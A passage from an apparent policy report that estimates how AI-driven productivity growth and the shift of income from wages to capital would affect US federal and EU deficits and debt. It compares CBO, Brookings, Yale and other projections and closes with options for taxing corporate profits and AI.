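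If highly paid jobs disappeared, Medicare's hospital fund would lose more revenue relative to its size than Social Security would. Because Social Security tax has a ceiling, the developer's job brings in only 2.3 times as much of that tax as the office worker's.

Social Security would save some money, because people who earn less qualify for smaller pensions. But most of that saving would come decades later, when today's workers retire. Medicare wouldn't save anything in this way, since its benefits don't depend on past earnings.

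OpenAI has cited the threat to safety-net programs as a reason to tax automated labor and investors' returns from AI. The federal government pays for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, and SNAP, which helps them buy food, from general revenue, so their funding doesn't depend only on wages. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* incorrectly lists both among the programs that payroll taxes fund.

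Congress could use general revenue for Social Security, as it already does for the parts of Medicare that cover doctors and prescription drugs. That would stop the automatic benefit cuts, but the money would have to come from other taxes, lower spending or more borrowing.

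## Projections of the US budget with faster AI growth

Most published projections find that faster growth from AI would reduce federal deficits but would not stop the debt from growing faster than the economy. They differ widely on how much AI would help, and this disagreement is more about government spending, interest rates and the tax on capital than about AI itself.

### The official forecast

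Most of these projections start from CBO's baseline, its projection of the budget if current law doesn't change. In February, CBO (2026) projected that the annual deficit would grow from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2026 to 6.7 percent, or $3.1 trillion, in 2036. Debt held by the public, which is what the government owes to investors, would rise from 101 to 120 percent of GDP over the same years. In CBO's longer projection, it would reach 175 percent in 2056.

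Interest costs cause much of the increase in the deficit. The primary deficit, which excludes interest, shrinks from 2.6 percent of GDP in 2026 to 2.1 percent in 2036.

The baseline already includes some growth from AI. CBO adds 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output growth that more workers or capital don't explain, for businesses outside farming over the next ten years. It has not published a figure for later decades. Even with this addition, real GDP (adjusted for inflation) grows by an average of only 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, according to CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026). The Trump administration expects 3.0 percent, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

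An extra 0.1 point of growth a year makes GDP about 1 percent larger after ten years. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Don't Count on Growth to Fix the Debt* (2026) estimates that this would reduce deficits by about $220 billion over the decade and debt by 1.6 percent of GDP in 2036. Most of the fall in the debt ratio comes from the larger economy. The committee expects debt of 122 percent of GDP in 2036, and with GDP 1 percent larger, the same debt would be about 121 percent. The $220 billion of avoided borrowing lowers the ratio by only another half a point.

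CBO had not changed its AI assumption by October. Its director, Phillip Swagel, said then that the next forecasts, due early in 2027, would incorporate the agency's views on AI and show stronger growth (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). He added that CBO had already detected an increase in total factor productivity. The 0.1-point assumption will therefore probably rise, though Swagel said the extra growth would not be enough to fix the deficit.

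Gaudette and Moller (2026) also estimate a modest effect in *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way. They combined productivity estimates from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an academic forecasting group, with CBO's rules of thumb. They found that AI would make real GDP 1.9 percent larger in 2035 and federal debt $435 billion smaller, a reduction equal to about 1 percent of that year's GDP.

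### Four scenarios to 2056

Dynan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI had a much larger effect than CBO assumes. In their first three scenarios, total factor productivity in businesses outside farming grows by 1.6 percent a year for 30 years, instead of the 1.1 percent in CBO's projection. In the fourth, it grows by 2.1 percent. Tax and spending laws stay the same in every scenario.

| Scenario | Who receives the extra income | Effect on jobs | GDP in 2056 | Debt in 2056, compared with the baseline (points of GDP) | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
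|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | – | – | 175 |
| 1. Shared gains | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | +16% | −39 | 136 |
| 2. More inequality | Richest fifth, as wages and profits | None | +16% | −49 | 126 |
| 3. Job losses, new jobs emerge | Richest fifth, as wages and profits | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | +16% | −49 | 126 |
| 4. Gains go to capital | Richest fifth, as capital income only | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | +35% | −49 | 126 |
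| 4, with gains to capital and labor | Richest fifth, as wages and profits | As above | +35% | −94 | 81 |

Debt falls further in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth of households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The government therefore collects about 5 cents more on each extra dollar of GDP, which adds up to nearly 12 percent of GDP over 30 years. Higher Medicaid spending offsets part of this, because poorer households gain no income and more of them still qualify.

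In the third scenario, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any time. The result is the same as in the second scenario because Dynan and colleagues assume that those still employed make up the lost output by working longer hours or becoming more skilled, and because they leave out the benefits that the displaced workers would claim. Debt would fall by less than 49 points if they counted those benefits, and by even less if the job losses reduced GDP.

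Productivity growth of 2.1 percent a year for 30 years would be faster than the average for any ten-year period since the Second World War. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, the best such period was 1959 to 1968, when growth averaged 1.9 percent.

### Why most of the improvement comes from spending

Of the 39 points in the first scenario, 30 come from federal non-interest spending growing more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, net of the effect of higher interest rates on that debt. Only 2 come from revenue. Rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets because the thresholds rise only with inflation or stay fixed, but after 30 years this raises revenue by just 0.14 percent of GDP.

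The projected effect on revenue is small partly because economists measure it as a share of GDP. Suppose GDP is $100, and the government collects $18 and spends $20 before interest. AI makes the economy 16 percent larger, so GDP is $116 and revenue, at 18.14 percent of GDP, is $21.04. If spending grows half as fast as GDP, it reaches $21.60 and the primary deficit falls from $2 to 56 cents. In dollars, revenue has risen by $3.04 and spending by $1.60, so the deficit seems to have shrunk because of higher revenue. As a share of GDP, revenue has risen only from 18 to 18.14 percent, while spending has fallen from 20 to 18.6 percent.

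However one measures it, the deficit shrinks only because spending lags. If spending also rose by 16 percent, to $23.20, the primary deficit would be $2.16, almost the same share of GDP as before.

Spending lags because of the rules that Dynan and colleagues apply, most of which they take from CBO.

| Type of spending | Response to faster economic growth |
|---|---|
| Social Security | New retirees' benefits rise with wages, but existing retirees' benefits rise only with prices |
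| Medicare | No response for ten years, then spending per person grows with GDP per person plus an allowance for rising costs |
| Medicaid and children's health insurance | Similar to Medicare, but fewer people are poor enough to qualify |
| Health insurance subsidies, food assistance, veterans' benefits and similar programs | None |
| Defense and other programs that Congress funds each year | Grows with inflation for ten years, then moves over five years to growing with GDP |

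The last row covers discretionary spending, which was 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 and shrinks to 4.5 percent by 2056 in the first scenario. When CBO tests the effect of faster growth, it assumes that growth doesn't change this spending at all, which would lower its share of GDP to 4.0 percent. Even without extra growth from AI, CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) shows discretionary spending falling relative to GDP every year after 2026.

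Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this happen. Defense spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and other discretionary spending, the smaller benefit programs and total revenue have shown none for six decades. As wages rise elsewhere, the government also has to pay more for the same nurses, engineers and soldiers. Dynan and colleagues therefore warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

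Some people would welcome a government that shrinks relative to the economy, since spending on its programs would still rise in dollars and most people would be richer. But Americans' median income, after inflation, has risen by more than 50 percent in half a century, and voters still show little support for higher taxes or lower benefits.

If all federal spending except interest kept pace with GDP, only 9 points of the 39-point reduction in debt would remain, and debt would reach about 166 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 136. That is an extreme case, because current law makes some spending grow more slowly than GDP. Retirees' Social Security checks will fall behind wages unless Congress votes to raise them, whereas Congress decides the defense budget every year. Debt would probably end up between the two figures.

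### Why doubling growth adds nothing when capital receives the gains

The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the second. If the gains went to both the wages and the capital income of the richest fifth, debt would fall by 94 points, almost twice as much as in the second scenario. When all the gains go to capital, Dynan and colleagues use a tax rate of 15 percent instead of 25.9 percent (see the section on shareholders), and debt falls by only 49 points.

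The government loses about 11 cents of tax on each extra dollar of GDP. By 2056 the economy is 35 percent larger, so the extra output is about a quarter of GDP and the lost tax is 2.8 percent of GDP a year. The loss grows gradually from near zero and totals roughly 46 percent of GDP over 30 years, very close to the 45-point gap between the two versions of the scenario.

So it is a coincidence that the second and fourth scenarios both reduce debt by 49 points. By the same calculation, each additional percentage point on the capital tax rate lowers debt in 2056 by about 4 points of GDP. Debt would fall by about 66 points if capital paid 19 percent, the rate before it is reduced to account for evasion, and by about 41 points at 13 percent, the estimate based on who owns listed shares.

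The spending rule matters even more here than in the first scenario. The government normally collects more than 17 percent of GDP, so extra output taxed at 15 percent lowers revenue relative to GDP, and all of the improvement has to come from slow spending growth. Doubling the 30 points from the first scenario gives about 60, more than the 49-point total. If spending kept pace with GDP, debt relative to GDP would be no lower than in the baseline, and perhaps a little higher, even though the economy would be a third larger.

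### What happens to interest rates

Faster growth helps with existing debt only if interest rates don't rise as much as growth does. A simple approximation shows why:

change in debt = (interest rate − growth rate) × debt + primary deficit

If debt is 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate and nominal GDP growth are both 4 percent, and the primary deficit is 2.5 percent of GDP, debt rises by 2.5 percentage points of GDP a year. If growth increases to 4.5 percent and the interest rate stays the same, debt rises by 2 points. If the interest rate also increases to 4.5 percent, debt rises by 2.5 points again.

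CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth does, because companies borrow more when investment pays better. The government still gains for a while, since it pays the old rate on a bond until the bond matures. In the first scenario, if rates didn't rise at all, the reduction in 2056 debt would be 51 percentage points of GDP instead of 39.

AI could push interest rates either way. Faster growth might attract foreign investors, whose money would hold rates down, while heavy spending on data centers and power plants would push them up. Ma reports that long-term Treasury yields had reached their highest level in 24 years by October, partly because of borrowing by the large AI companies. Expected rate increases by the Federal Reserve, high oil prices and the size of the federal debt also contributed. CBO's next baseline may well start from higher rates than its February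 forecast, which put the rate on ten-year Treasury notes at 4.3 percent in 2027, according to the reporters Lawder and Cowan.

More debt by itself also raises interest rates. Swagel estimates that each percentage point increase in the debt-to-GDP ratio adds about 0.015 percentage point to long-term rates. The 19-point rise that CBO projects by 2036 would therefore add about 0.3 point. On a debt of about $56 trillion, that would eventually add around $160 billion a year in interest costs, which the government would also have to borrow.

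### The Brookings estimate and its five offsetting forces

In a July working paper for Brookings, the economists Ben Harris, Neil Mehrotra and William Overcash look only ten years ahead. In their model, a "once-in-a-generation" rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent. Compared with the 6.7 percent deficit that CBO projects for 2036, that is a reduction of almost 5 percentage points, or about $2.2 trillion in that year.

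That is the result for a broad boom like those of the past. The paper has three other scenarios: one that disrupts the labor market, one that mainly affects health care, and one that combines all three kinds of change. Five forces specific to AI then take back more than half of the gain:

- People live longer, so the government pays more in Social Security and Medicare.
- Fewer people work, and more of them claim income support.
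- Income moves from wages to capital, which the government taxes less.
- Interest rates rise.
- The United States spends more on defense to keep up in an AI arms race.

Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, quantifies four of the five forces. In the disruptive scenarios, there are 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036 and 6 million fewer at work. Interest costs are about $60 billion higher by 2036, and defense spending rises by more than $350 billion in total over the decade. According to Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix the $40*, the five forces cancel between half and two-thirds of the improvement in the deficit. The 2036 deficit would then be about 4.3 to 5.1 percent of GDP, below 6.7 percent but still above the 3.8 percent average of the past 50 years.

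In a rough calculation, 6 million fewer workers cost about $140 billion a year, since federal taxes on labor come to about $23,000 for each person in the labor force. Three million more retirees, at $42,400 each, cost about $130 billion. Adding $60 billion for interest and $35 billion for an average year of extra defense spending gives about $360 billion. Pay and benefits will be higher by 2036, which might bring the total to $480 billion, still well short of $1.1 trillion, which is half of the $2.2 trillion. The rest presumably comes from the shift toward lightly taxed capital and from the output that the missing workers would have produced.

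The health effect is the hardest of the five to predict. AI could make treatment cheaper, but it could also increase the amount of treatment people want and the number of years they need it. In an earlier paper, *The Fiscal Frontier*, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) estimated that AI's effects on health care and lifespans alone could raise the 2044 deficit by 1.63 percent of GDP or lower it by 0.82 percent of GDP.

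The $60 billion for interest looks low compared with CBO's method. It equals a rise in rates of only about 0.1 percentage point on the $56 trillion of debt that CBO projects for 2036. If rates rose by half a point, as in the first three scenarios of Dynan and colleagues, and the government had refinanced most of its debt by then, the added interest would be closer to $280 billion.

### Two studies from Yale

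The Budget Lab at Yale University published one study of AI and the budget in May and another in July. The May study took its growth assumptions from a survey of economists, technologists and others about the likely effects of AI. It assumes productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*.

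| Yale's May study | Debt in 2035 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Surge, fewer people working, $42,400 a year for each displaced worker | 112 |
| Surge, fewer people working, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | 108 |
| Surge, full employment | 100.3 |

The two support levels match what the government spends on each retiree and on each unemployed worker, according to Fortune (2026). With full employment, the deficit in 2035 is 3.7 percent of GDP instead of 6.2 percent, and the debt stays roughly where it is now.

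The 4-point gap between the two levels of support is worth about $1.8 trillion in 2035. Since the more generous support costs $36,900 more per person each year, about 5 million people seem to receive it in an average year of Yale's model, close to the 6 million missing workers in the Brookings paper. Supporting 5 million people for ten years at $5,500 each per year would cost only about 0.6 percent of GDP. Nearly all of the gap between 100 and 108 percent must therefore come from lost output and lost tax revenue rather than from benefits.

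Gaudette and Moller quote smaller effects from the same study. In what they call the middle case, the surge reduces the deficit by 1.63 percentage points of GDP in 2035, or by 0.78 points if fewer people work and the government spends more on displaced workers. The larger figures probably come from a more optimistic forecast in the same survey.

The July study, which estimates only revenue, projects up to $216 billion more in 2030 under rapid growth. According to Axios, that projection assumes GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year and a falling labor share. CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, about ten times the projected revenue gain. If AI adds only a little to growth, the study finds hardly any change in revenue.

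Without the shift toward capital, revenue would rise about twice as much, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America's debt?*, which summarizes a *New York Times* article. CBO's figures support this. If GDP grew by 3.3 percent a year from 2027 instead of 1.8 percent, it would be about 6 percent larger in 2030. CBO's projections imply revenue of about $6.6 trillion that year, so 6 percent more would be about $400 billion. Yale's figure of $216 billion is a little more than half of that.

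GDP in 2030 would be about $2.2 trillion higher, so the government would collect roughly 10 cents of each extra dollar, even less than the 15 cents that Dynan and colleagues assume. One likely reason is that the labor share falls across the whole economy, so some income that workers would have received without the extra growth becomes profit, which is taxed less.

### How the models differ

| Projection | Horizon | Growth | Tax on capital | Spending rule | Interest rates |
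|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | 2036 | Real GDP 1.8% a year, with 0.1 point of productivity growth from AI | Current law, no shift to profits | Current law | Little change after 2027 |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 1 | 2056 | Productivity growth up 0.5 point | No shift to profits | Lags GDP | Up about 0.5 point |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 4 | 2056 | Productivity growth up 1 point | 15% on all the extra income | Lags GDP | Up about 1 point |
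| Brookings | 2036 | "Once-in-a-generation" productivity boom | Lower than on wages | More retirees, income support and defense | Higher, costing about $60 billion in 2036 |
| Yale, May | 2035 | Productivity 2.5% a year | Not varied | $5,500 or $42,400 per displaced worker | Higher when growth is faster |
| Yale, July | 2030 | Real GDP 3.3% a year | Lower than on wages, and labor share falls | Revenue only | Revenue only |

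The results of the first scenario in Dynan and colleagues depend mainly on the spending rule, and the tax on capital determines how much the fourth scenario differs from the first. In the Brookings paper, the growth rate has by far the largest effect on the deficit. In Yale's May study, productivity matters most, followed by the number of people who keep working. In the July study, the shift to capital halves the gain.

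A lag in spending has little effect by 2030 but a very large one by 2056, so the 30-year results depend much more on what future Congresses do. Companies are deducting the cost of their AI equipment now, but most of the profit it earns may come after the short projections end.

### How much growth would be enough

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States would grow its way out of its debt with 3 percent growth. Other estimates of the real growth needed to stop debt rising relative to GDP are higher:

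- The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget calculates 3.3 percent a year over the next decade, or 3.7 percent if Congress extends temporary tax and spending policies and certain tariffs disappear.
- The Penn Wharton Budget Model puts it at 3.5 to 4 percent, according to Ma.
- Swagel's rough answer was 5 to 6 percent, or 7 to 8 percent including inflation, with interest rates of 4 to 5 percent.

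The formula for debt explains most of the gap between the committee and Swagel. When debt equals 100 percent of GDP, it stays at that share if the growth rate exceeds the interest rate by as many percentage points as the primary deficit is a percentage of GDP. Swagel's figures put growth about 3 points above the interest rate, which is roughly what a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP requires. He seems to have assumed that the deficit wouldn't shrink as the economy grew. With the committee's 3.3 percent real growth and inflation of 2 percent, nominal growth would be less than a point above an interest rate of 4.5 percent. The primary deficit would then have to fall to about 1 percent of GDP, which again means letting spending grow more slowly than the economy.

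The committee's figures also show how fast the economy must grow in the Brookings paper's boom. The committee calculates that average growth of 4.4 percent would cut the deficit to 3 percent of GDP by 2036, and that growth of 7.2 percent would balance the budget. A deficit of 2 percent would therefore need growth of a little over 5 percent a year, unless AI also made government programs much cheaper. The US economy has grown by 3 percent or more in only four of the past 20 years. The committee adds that the required growth would be significantly higher if most of the gains went to capital.

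None of these budget models covers growth as fast as the 15 percent a year in the Anthropic Institute scenario described in the previous section. At that rate, and with interest at 4.5 percent, debt would fall from 100 to about 92 percent of GDP in one year. CBO's method assumes that interest rates rise as much as growth does. In that case, most of the benefit would disappear as the government refinanced its old debt.

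## What AI could do to budgets in countries with large public services

In the US projections, debt fell mainly because federal spending grew more slowly than GDP. European governments might struggle to do the same, because they pay for most health care and education out of taxes, and people tend to want more of both as they get richer. Bastani and colleagues estimate that automation could make the European Union's economy 12 percent larger and still widen deficits by nearly 1 percent of output, if public services keep up with demand. If governments kept services at today's level, deficits would shrink by about 1.5 percent of output.

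### The deficit equation

Bastani and colleagues divide the economy into two sectors. Public services cover public administration, defense, education, health and social work, and the market sector covers everything else. They express the government's primary deficit as a share of value added. (Value added is GDP before taxes on products, and is about a tenth smaller than GDP in the EU.)

deficit = services − (labor rate × labor share) − (capital rate × capital share) − (consumption rate × market share) − other items

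"Services" is the cost of public services, which was 18.3 percent of EU value added in 2023. Workers received 51.9 percent of value added and owners of capital 48.1 percent. Governments took an average of 37.0 percent of labor income and 19.6 percent of capital income. The market share is the 81.7 percent of value added that households buy from the market sector, and they pay consumption tax on it at an average of 19.6 percent. (The capital and consumption rates match by chance.)

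"Other items" are the remaining taxes minus pensions, other cash benefits and all other spending. Bastani and colleagues hold tax rates and these items' share of value added constant. The deficit then changes only if public services' share of the economy changes or income moves between labor and capital.

### The same boom with two spending policies

In the benchmark scenario, the share of market-sector tasks done by machines rises from 54 to 59 percent. In public services it rises by 2.5 points, from about 22 to 25 percent, because people may prefer a human nurse or teacher and regulations may require one. As in the task model described earlier, machines start out 20 percent cheaper than workers, all displaced workers find other tasks, and investors supply the extra machines at an unchanged price.

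Bastani and colleagues then compare two extremes. In one, governments expand services to the quantity households would choose if they paid the full cost themselves. In the other, governments keep providing exactly the same school places, hospital treatments and hours of care. The table applies the model to €100 of value added.

| | Before AI (€) | After, services follow demand (€) | After, services fixed (€) |
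|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | 100.0 | 112.6 | 114.3 |
| Labor income | 51.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Tax on labor | 19.2 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Tax on capital | 9.4 | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| Tax on consumption | 16.0 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| Cost of public services | 18.3 | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Left for pensions and everything else | 26.3 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| The same, as % of value added | 26.3 | 25.5 | 27.9 |

When public services follow demand, tax revenue rises by about 10.5 percent in euros, while value added rises by 12.6 percent. Real output grows slightly less, by 12.3 percent, because part of the increase in value added is the higher cost of services. The money left for everything other than services falls by 0.87 percent of value added, and the deficit increases by the same amount. When services stay fixed, the money left for everything else rises by 1.54 percent of value added. Output also grows more, by 14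 percent, because workers the public sector no longer needs move to the market sector.

Growth can therefore pay for a 7.3 percent increase in public services without affecting the deficit, less than the 11.3 percent that households would choose. Keeping services fixed would be politically difficult, since private consumption would rise by 17 percent while schools and hospitals provided no more than before.

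### Why the rising cost of services matters so little

Economists have long expected public services to become more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. A school has to pay a teacher roughly what she could earn elsewhere, so her salary rises with wages in other industries even if she teaches the same number of children. This is called the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

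Higher spending on public services accounts for less than 0.1 point of the 0.87-point increase in the deficit. Wages rise only 2.8 percent in the benchmark, because most of the gains go to the owners of machines, whose income rises 23 percent. Labor makes up about 78 percent of the cost of public services, and automation lowers some of that cost, so services become only 1.5 percent more expensive. Households then want about 1 percent less of them relative to other goods. Spending on services rises from 18.30 to 18.37 percent of value added.

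The other 0.79 point comes from the tax base. Labor's share of income falls by about 4.5 points, and governments collect 17.4 cents less on each euro that moves from labor to capital. Multiplying the two gives 0.79. In a growing economy this loss would be easy to cover if services took a smaller share of output, but their share doesn't shrink when they follow demand.

The Baumol effect could be larger than this. Bastani and colleagues assume that demand for services rises in proportion to income, but US health spending has risen faster than income.

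In one model, the deficit would rise slightly more if hospitals and schools automated as fast as private companies than if they didn't automate. If machines took over 5 percentage points of tasks in both sectors, the deficit would rise by 0.92 percent of value added, compared with 0.83 percent if only private companies automated. Private-sector productivity determines wages in the model, so extra automation in hospitals leaves total pay unchanged and all the extra income goes to capital. As the economy grows, people want more services, but governments collect less tax from each extra euro.

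AI that helps public employees without replacing them reduces the deficit. If a doctor can diagnose more patients in a day, each diagnosis costs less, and no income moves from labor to capital. Arun Advani of Warwick University describes a similar possibility in the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world*, in which AI raises wages and consumption and also makes public services cheaper to run.

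### How large the benchmark is

The benchmark assumes a 5-point shift in the market sector. Labor's share of income has fallen by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in recent decades, so a shift that large equals 25 to 50 years of that trend. If the shift were only 1 point, with half a point in public services, the deficit would rise by 0.17 percent of value added.

The 12 percent growth in output is also near the top of other estimates. *AI Meets Trade*, a working paper on OECD and G20 countries, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person over the next decade. Reaching 12 percent would take about 12 years at the top of that range and more than a century at the bottom.

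The extra deficit, about 0.8 percent of GDP, is smaller than the projected cost of aging. The European Commission's 2024 Ageing Report projects that age-related public spending will rise by 1.2 percent of GDP between 2022 and 2070. An OECD working paper from June 2026 finds that aging could also lower the average member's tax revenue by one point of GDP by 2060, and by more than two points in over ten countries, according to Regfollower. AI would add to this budget pressure if public services kept up with demand, but would offset much of it if they didn't.

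### Differences between countries

Bastani and colleagues apply the benchmark to all 27 EU countries. In every country, the deficit rises when services follow demand and falls when they stay fixed. The table shows seven of the 27.

| Country | Labor tax rate minus capital tax rate (points) | Public services (% of value added) | Change in deficit, services follow demand (points) | Change in deficit, services fixed (points) |
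|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 29.1 | 16.1 | +1.43 | −0.98 |
| Greece | 27.7 | 17.5 | +1.38 | −1.77 |
| Ireland | 22.4 | 9.6 | +1.20 | −1.28 |
| Sweden | 22.6 | 20.8 | +1.10 | −1.65 |
| Germany | 17.5 | 19.1 | +0.86 | −1.30 |
| France | 11.6 | 21.3 | +0.59 | −1.93 |
| Netherlands | 7.1 | 20.9 | +0.42 | −2.53 |
| EU-27 | 17.4 | 18.3 | +0.87 | −1.54 |

When public services follow demand, the gap between the tax rates on labor and capital affects the deficit much more than the size of the public sector does. France spends a larger share of its output on public services than Slovakia does, but its deficit rises less than half as much. France taxes labor at 39 percent and capital at 27 percent, while Slovakia taxes labor at 38 percent and capital at only 9 percent.

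Some of the rankings depend on how statisticians classify income. Greece has many self-employed people, and Bastani and colleagues count all self-employment earnings as capital income. If two-thirds of those earnings count as labor income instead, Greece drops from second place to twenty-third. Sweden's increase falls from 1.10 to 0.91 points if its large payroll taxes count as labor income. Ireland's figures partly reflect the profits that multinationals report there.

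### When foreigners own the machines

The benchmark assumes that residents own all the capital, but American companies sell many of the AI systems that Europeans use. If foreign investors finance all the extra machines and governments keep services fixed, about €13 of the €114 of value added goes abroad. If countries also tax capital income only where its owners live, European governments lose about €2.50 of capital tax and another €2.50 of consumption tax, because the owners spend the money in their own countries. The deficit then rises by 2.9 percent of value added instead of falling by 1.5 percent.

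The deficit also rises by 2.9 percent if services follow demand, because residents' income grows only through wages and they want hardly any more services. If governments instead tax the profits where the machines operate, the deficit rises by only 0.2 percent with fixed services and 0.8 percent when services follow demand.

Real tax systems fall between the two cases, because a European country can tax a data center on its own territory but little of the profit on AI services sold from abroad.

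With services fixed, governments would have about €26.80 left for pensions and everything else, slightly more than the €26.30 they started with, so the 2.9 percent is less serious than it sounds. The deficit rises because the model assumes that pensions and other items grow as fast as domestic value added, even though residents' income grows by little more than 1 percent.

### Benefits that follow prices or wages

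Few governments tie cash benefits to the size of the economy. France normally raises public pensions in line with prices, while Germany ties them mainly to wages. Britain raises its state pension by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 percent.

Pensions and other cash benefits cost EU governments 17.6 percent of value added in 2023. In the benchmark where services follow demand, that share falls by 2.0 points if benefits rise only with prices and by 1.5 points if they rise with wages. Either saving would more than offset the 0.87-point increase in the deficit, leaving it about 1.1 or 0.7 points smaller. Either saving also exceeds the extra pressure on the deficit in all nine EU scenarios in which services follow demand.

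The assumption about benefits therefore matters more than any of the tax rates. A pensioner whose €1,000 a month rises with wages would get €1,028 while the economy grew by more than 12 percent, so she would fall behind people who own capital.

The calculation probably overstates the saving. It measures benefits before tax, and governments recover part of what they pay in pensions through income tax. It also leaves out any increase in the number of people who claim benefits.

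### What the model leaves out

The model does not include unemployment. For each 1 percent of pay that disappears, governments would lose labor taxes worth about 0.2 percent of value added. If 5 percent of workers lost their jobs and never found others, the lost tax would exceed the benchmark increase in the deficit, before counting unemployment benefits or any tax on their employers' higher profits.

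The main model also leaves out economic rent. If AI created rents worth 2 percent of value added and governments taxed them at 30 percent instead of 19.6, the deficit would be about 0.2 percentage points smaller. If those rents went to foreign companies that paid their tax elsewhere, Europe would gain nothing from them.

Tax rates never change in the model. In practice, rising wages would push some workers into higher brackets, as in the US projections, and governments could also raise rates.

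The deficit changes less if the stock of machines can't grow, which is the case where automation lowers wages (here by 9 to 10 percent). The deficit then rises by 0.47 percent of value added if public services follow demand, and falls by 0.34 percent if they stay fixed.

### The Windfall Trust's simulation

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, a study by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues for the Windfall Trust, simulates the job losses that Bastani and colleagues leave out. It models an "average OECD country" in six scenarios. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the most favorable scenario and up to 15 percent lower in the least favorable. Including the cost of supporting displaced workers, the loss is as large as 28 percent.

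The simulated losses come from wages turning into profits that governments tax less, from profits going to companies based abroad, and from gains that reach consumers as lower prices or free services. The first two also appear in Bastani and colleagues' model, but they don't reduce revenue there. With public services held fixed, revenue grows by 13 percent if residents own the new machines and by about 2 percent if foreigners do. Foreign ownership alone can remove most of the growth in revenue, but revenue falls a lot only if many people stop earning.

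The Financial Times reports that even in the mildest scenario, "low impact", 12 percent of workers are displaced, including translators, junior developers and paralegals, while domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains. Nearly half of the average OECD country's revenue comes from taxes on labor, so permanently losing 12 percent of pay would reduce revenue by roughly 6 percent. Taxes on higher profits, extra spending and new jobs would presumably offset most of that loss.

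The worst case, a 15 percent fall in revenue, would require a much larger loss of pay. If none of the lost pay came back as taxable income, about 30 percent of all pay would have to disappear, averaged over the ten years, for lost labor taxes alone to reduce revenue that much. Counting the VAT that displaced workers no longer pay, a little over 20 percent might be enough. If the losses grew steadily from zero, that average would mean more than 40 percent of pay was gone by the tenth year.

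The cost of support is consistent with job losses on that scale. If the 15 and 28 percent figures describe the same scenario, support costs 13 percent of revenue, or a little over 4 percent of GDP. In a country with a GDP of €100,000 per worker, that would provide each displaced worker with roughly €22,000 a year if 20 percent of workers were displaced, or €15,000 if 30 percent were. Ieong and colleagues call their spending assumptions relatively modest.

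Europe and other rich economies had seen nothing like this by mid-2026. The OECD's June outlook found "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from AI at the industry level, according to Fortune (2026). In most countries, job vacancies grew faster over the year to April in the industries most exposed to AI than in other industries, and companies struggled to find workers with digital skills. Industry figures can hide losses in particular occupations, and a ten-year simulation could still prove right after a slow start. Ieong and colleagues say their results are not predictions, and have published an interactive simulator so that others can change the assumptions.

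## Proposals for taxing profits, consumption or AI itself

Governments that lose wage tax revenue to AI could try to replace it by taxing company profits, shareholders' gains, household spending or the AI systems themselves, or by taking a public stake in the companies that sell those systems. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes narrower options, such as a water fee for data centers and a tax on layoffs.

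Few of these ideas have an official revenue estimate, but an earlier example can be used to test them. A five-point fall in labor's share of the $32 trillion US economy would move $1.6 trillion a year from wages to profits. At tax rates of 26 percent on labor and 15 percent on capital, the federal government would lose about $175 billion a year.

### A higher corporate rate and smaller deductions

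The simplest proposal is to raise the 21 percent corporate rate. Liscow, cited by Dynan and colleagues, wants to return it to its historical level. The rate was 35 percent until 2018. York's figures imply that each percentage point brings in about $16 billion a year now, or $23 billion under CBO's projections from before the 2025 tax law. Replacing the lost $175 billion would therefore take a rate of roughly 29 to 32 percent. The extra profits would lower that figure a little, and profit shifting would raise it.

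Under a higher corporate tax rate, all shareholders would pay, including the foreign investors and pension funds that owe little or nothing on dividends and gains. But Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lose money and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The revenue would come from chip makers, cloud companies and every other profitable business.

Opponents' objection that a higher rate would discourage investment is weaker than it sounds as long as companies can expense equipment, because the government's share of the cost rises along with its share of the return. Debt is a bigger problem, because a higher rate would increase the subsidy for data centers built with borrowed money. In the earlier example of a $100 server that earns only the normal return, borrowing the after-tax cost saves the company $1.16 in tax. At a 32 percent rate, it would save $1.52.

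Companies could also move more profit abroad. Bills by Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders would tax offshore profits that other countries tax too lightly. The Windfall Trust wants governments to raise the global minimum tax rate for the most profitable digital companies.

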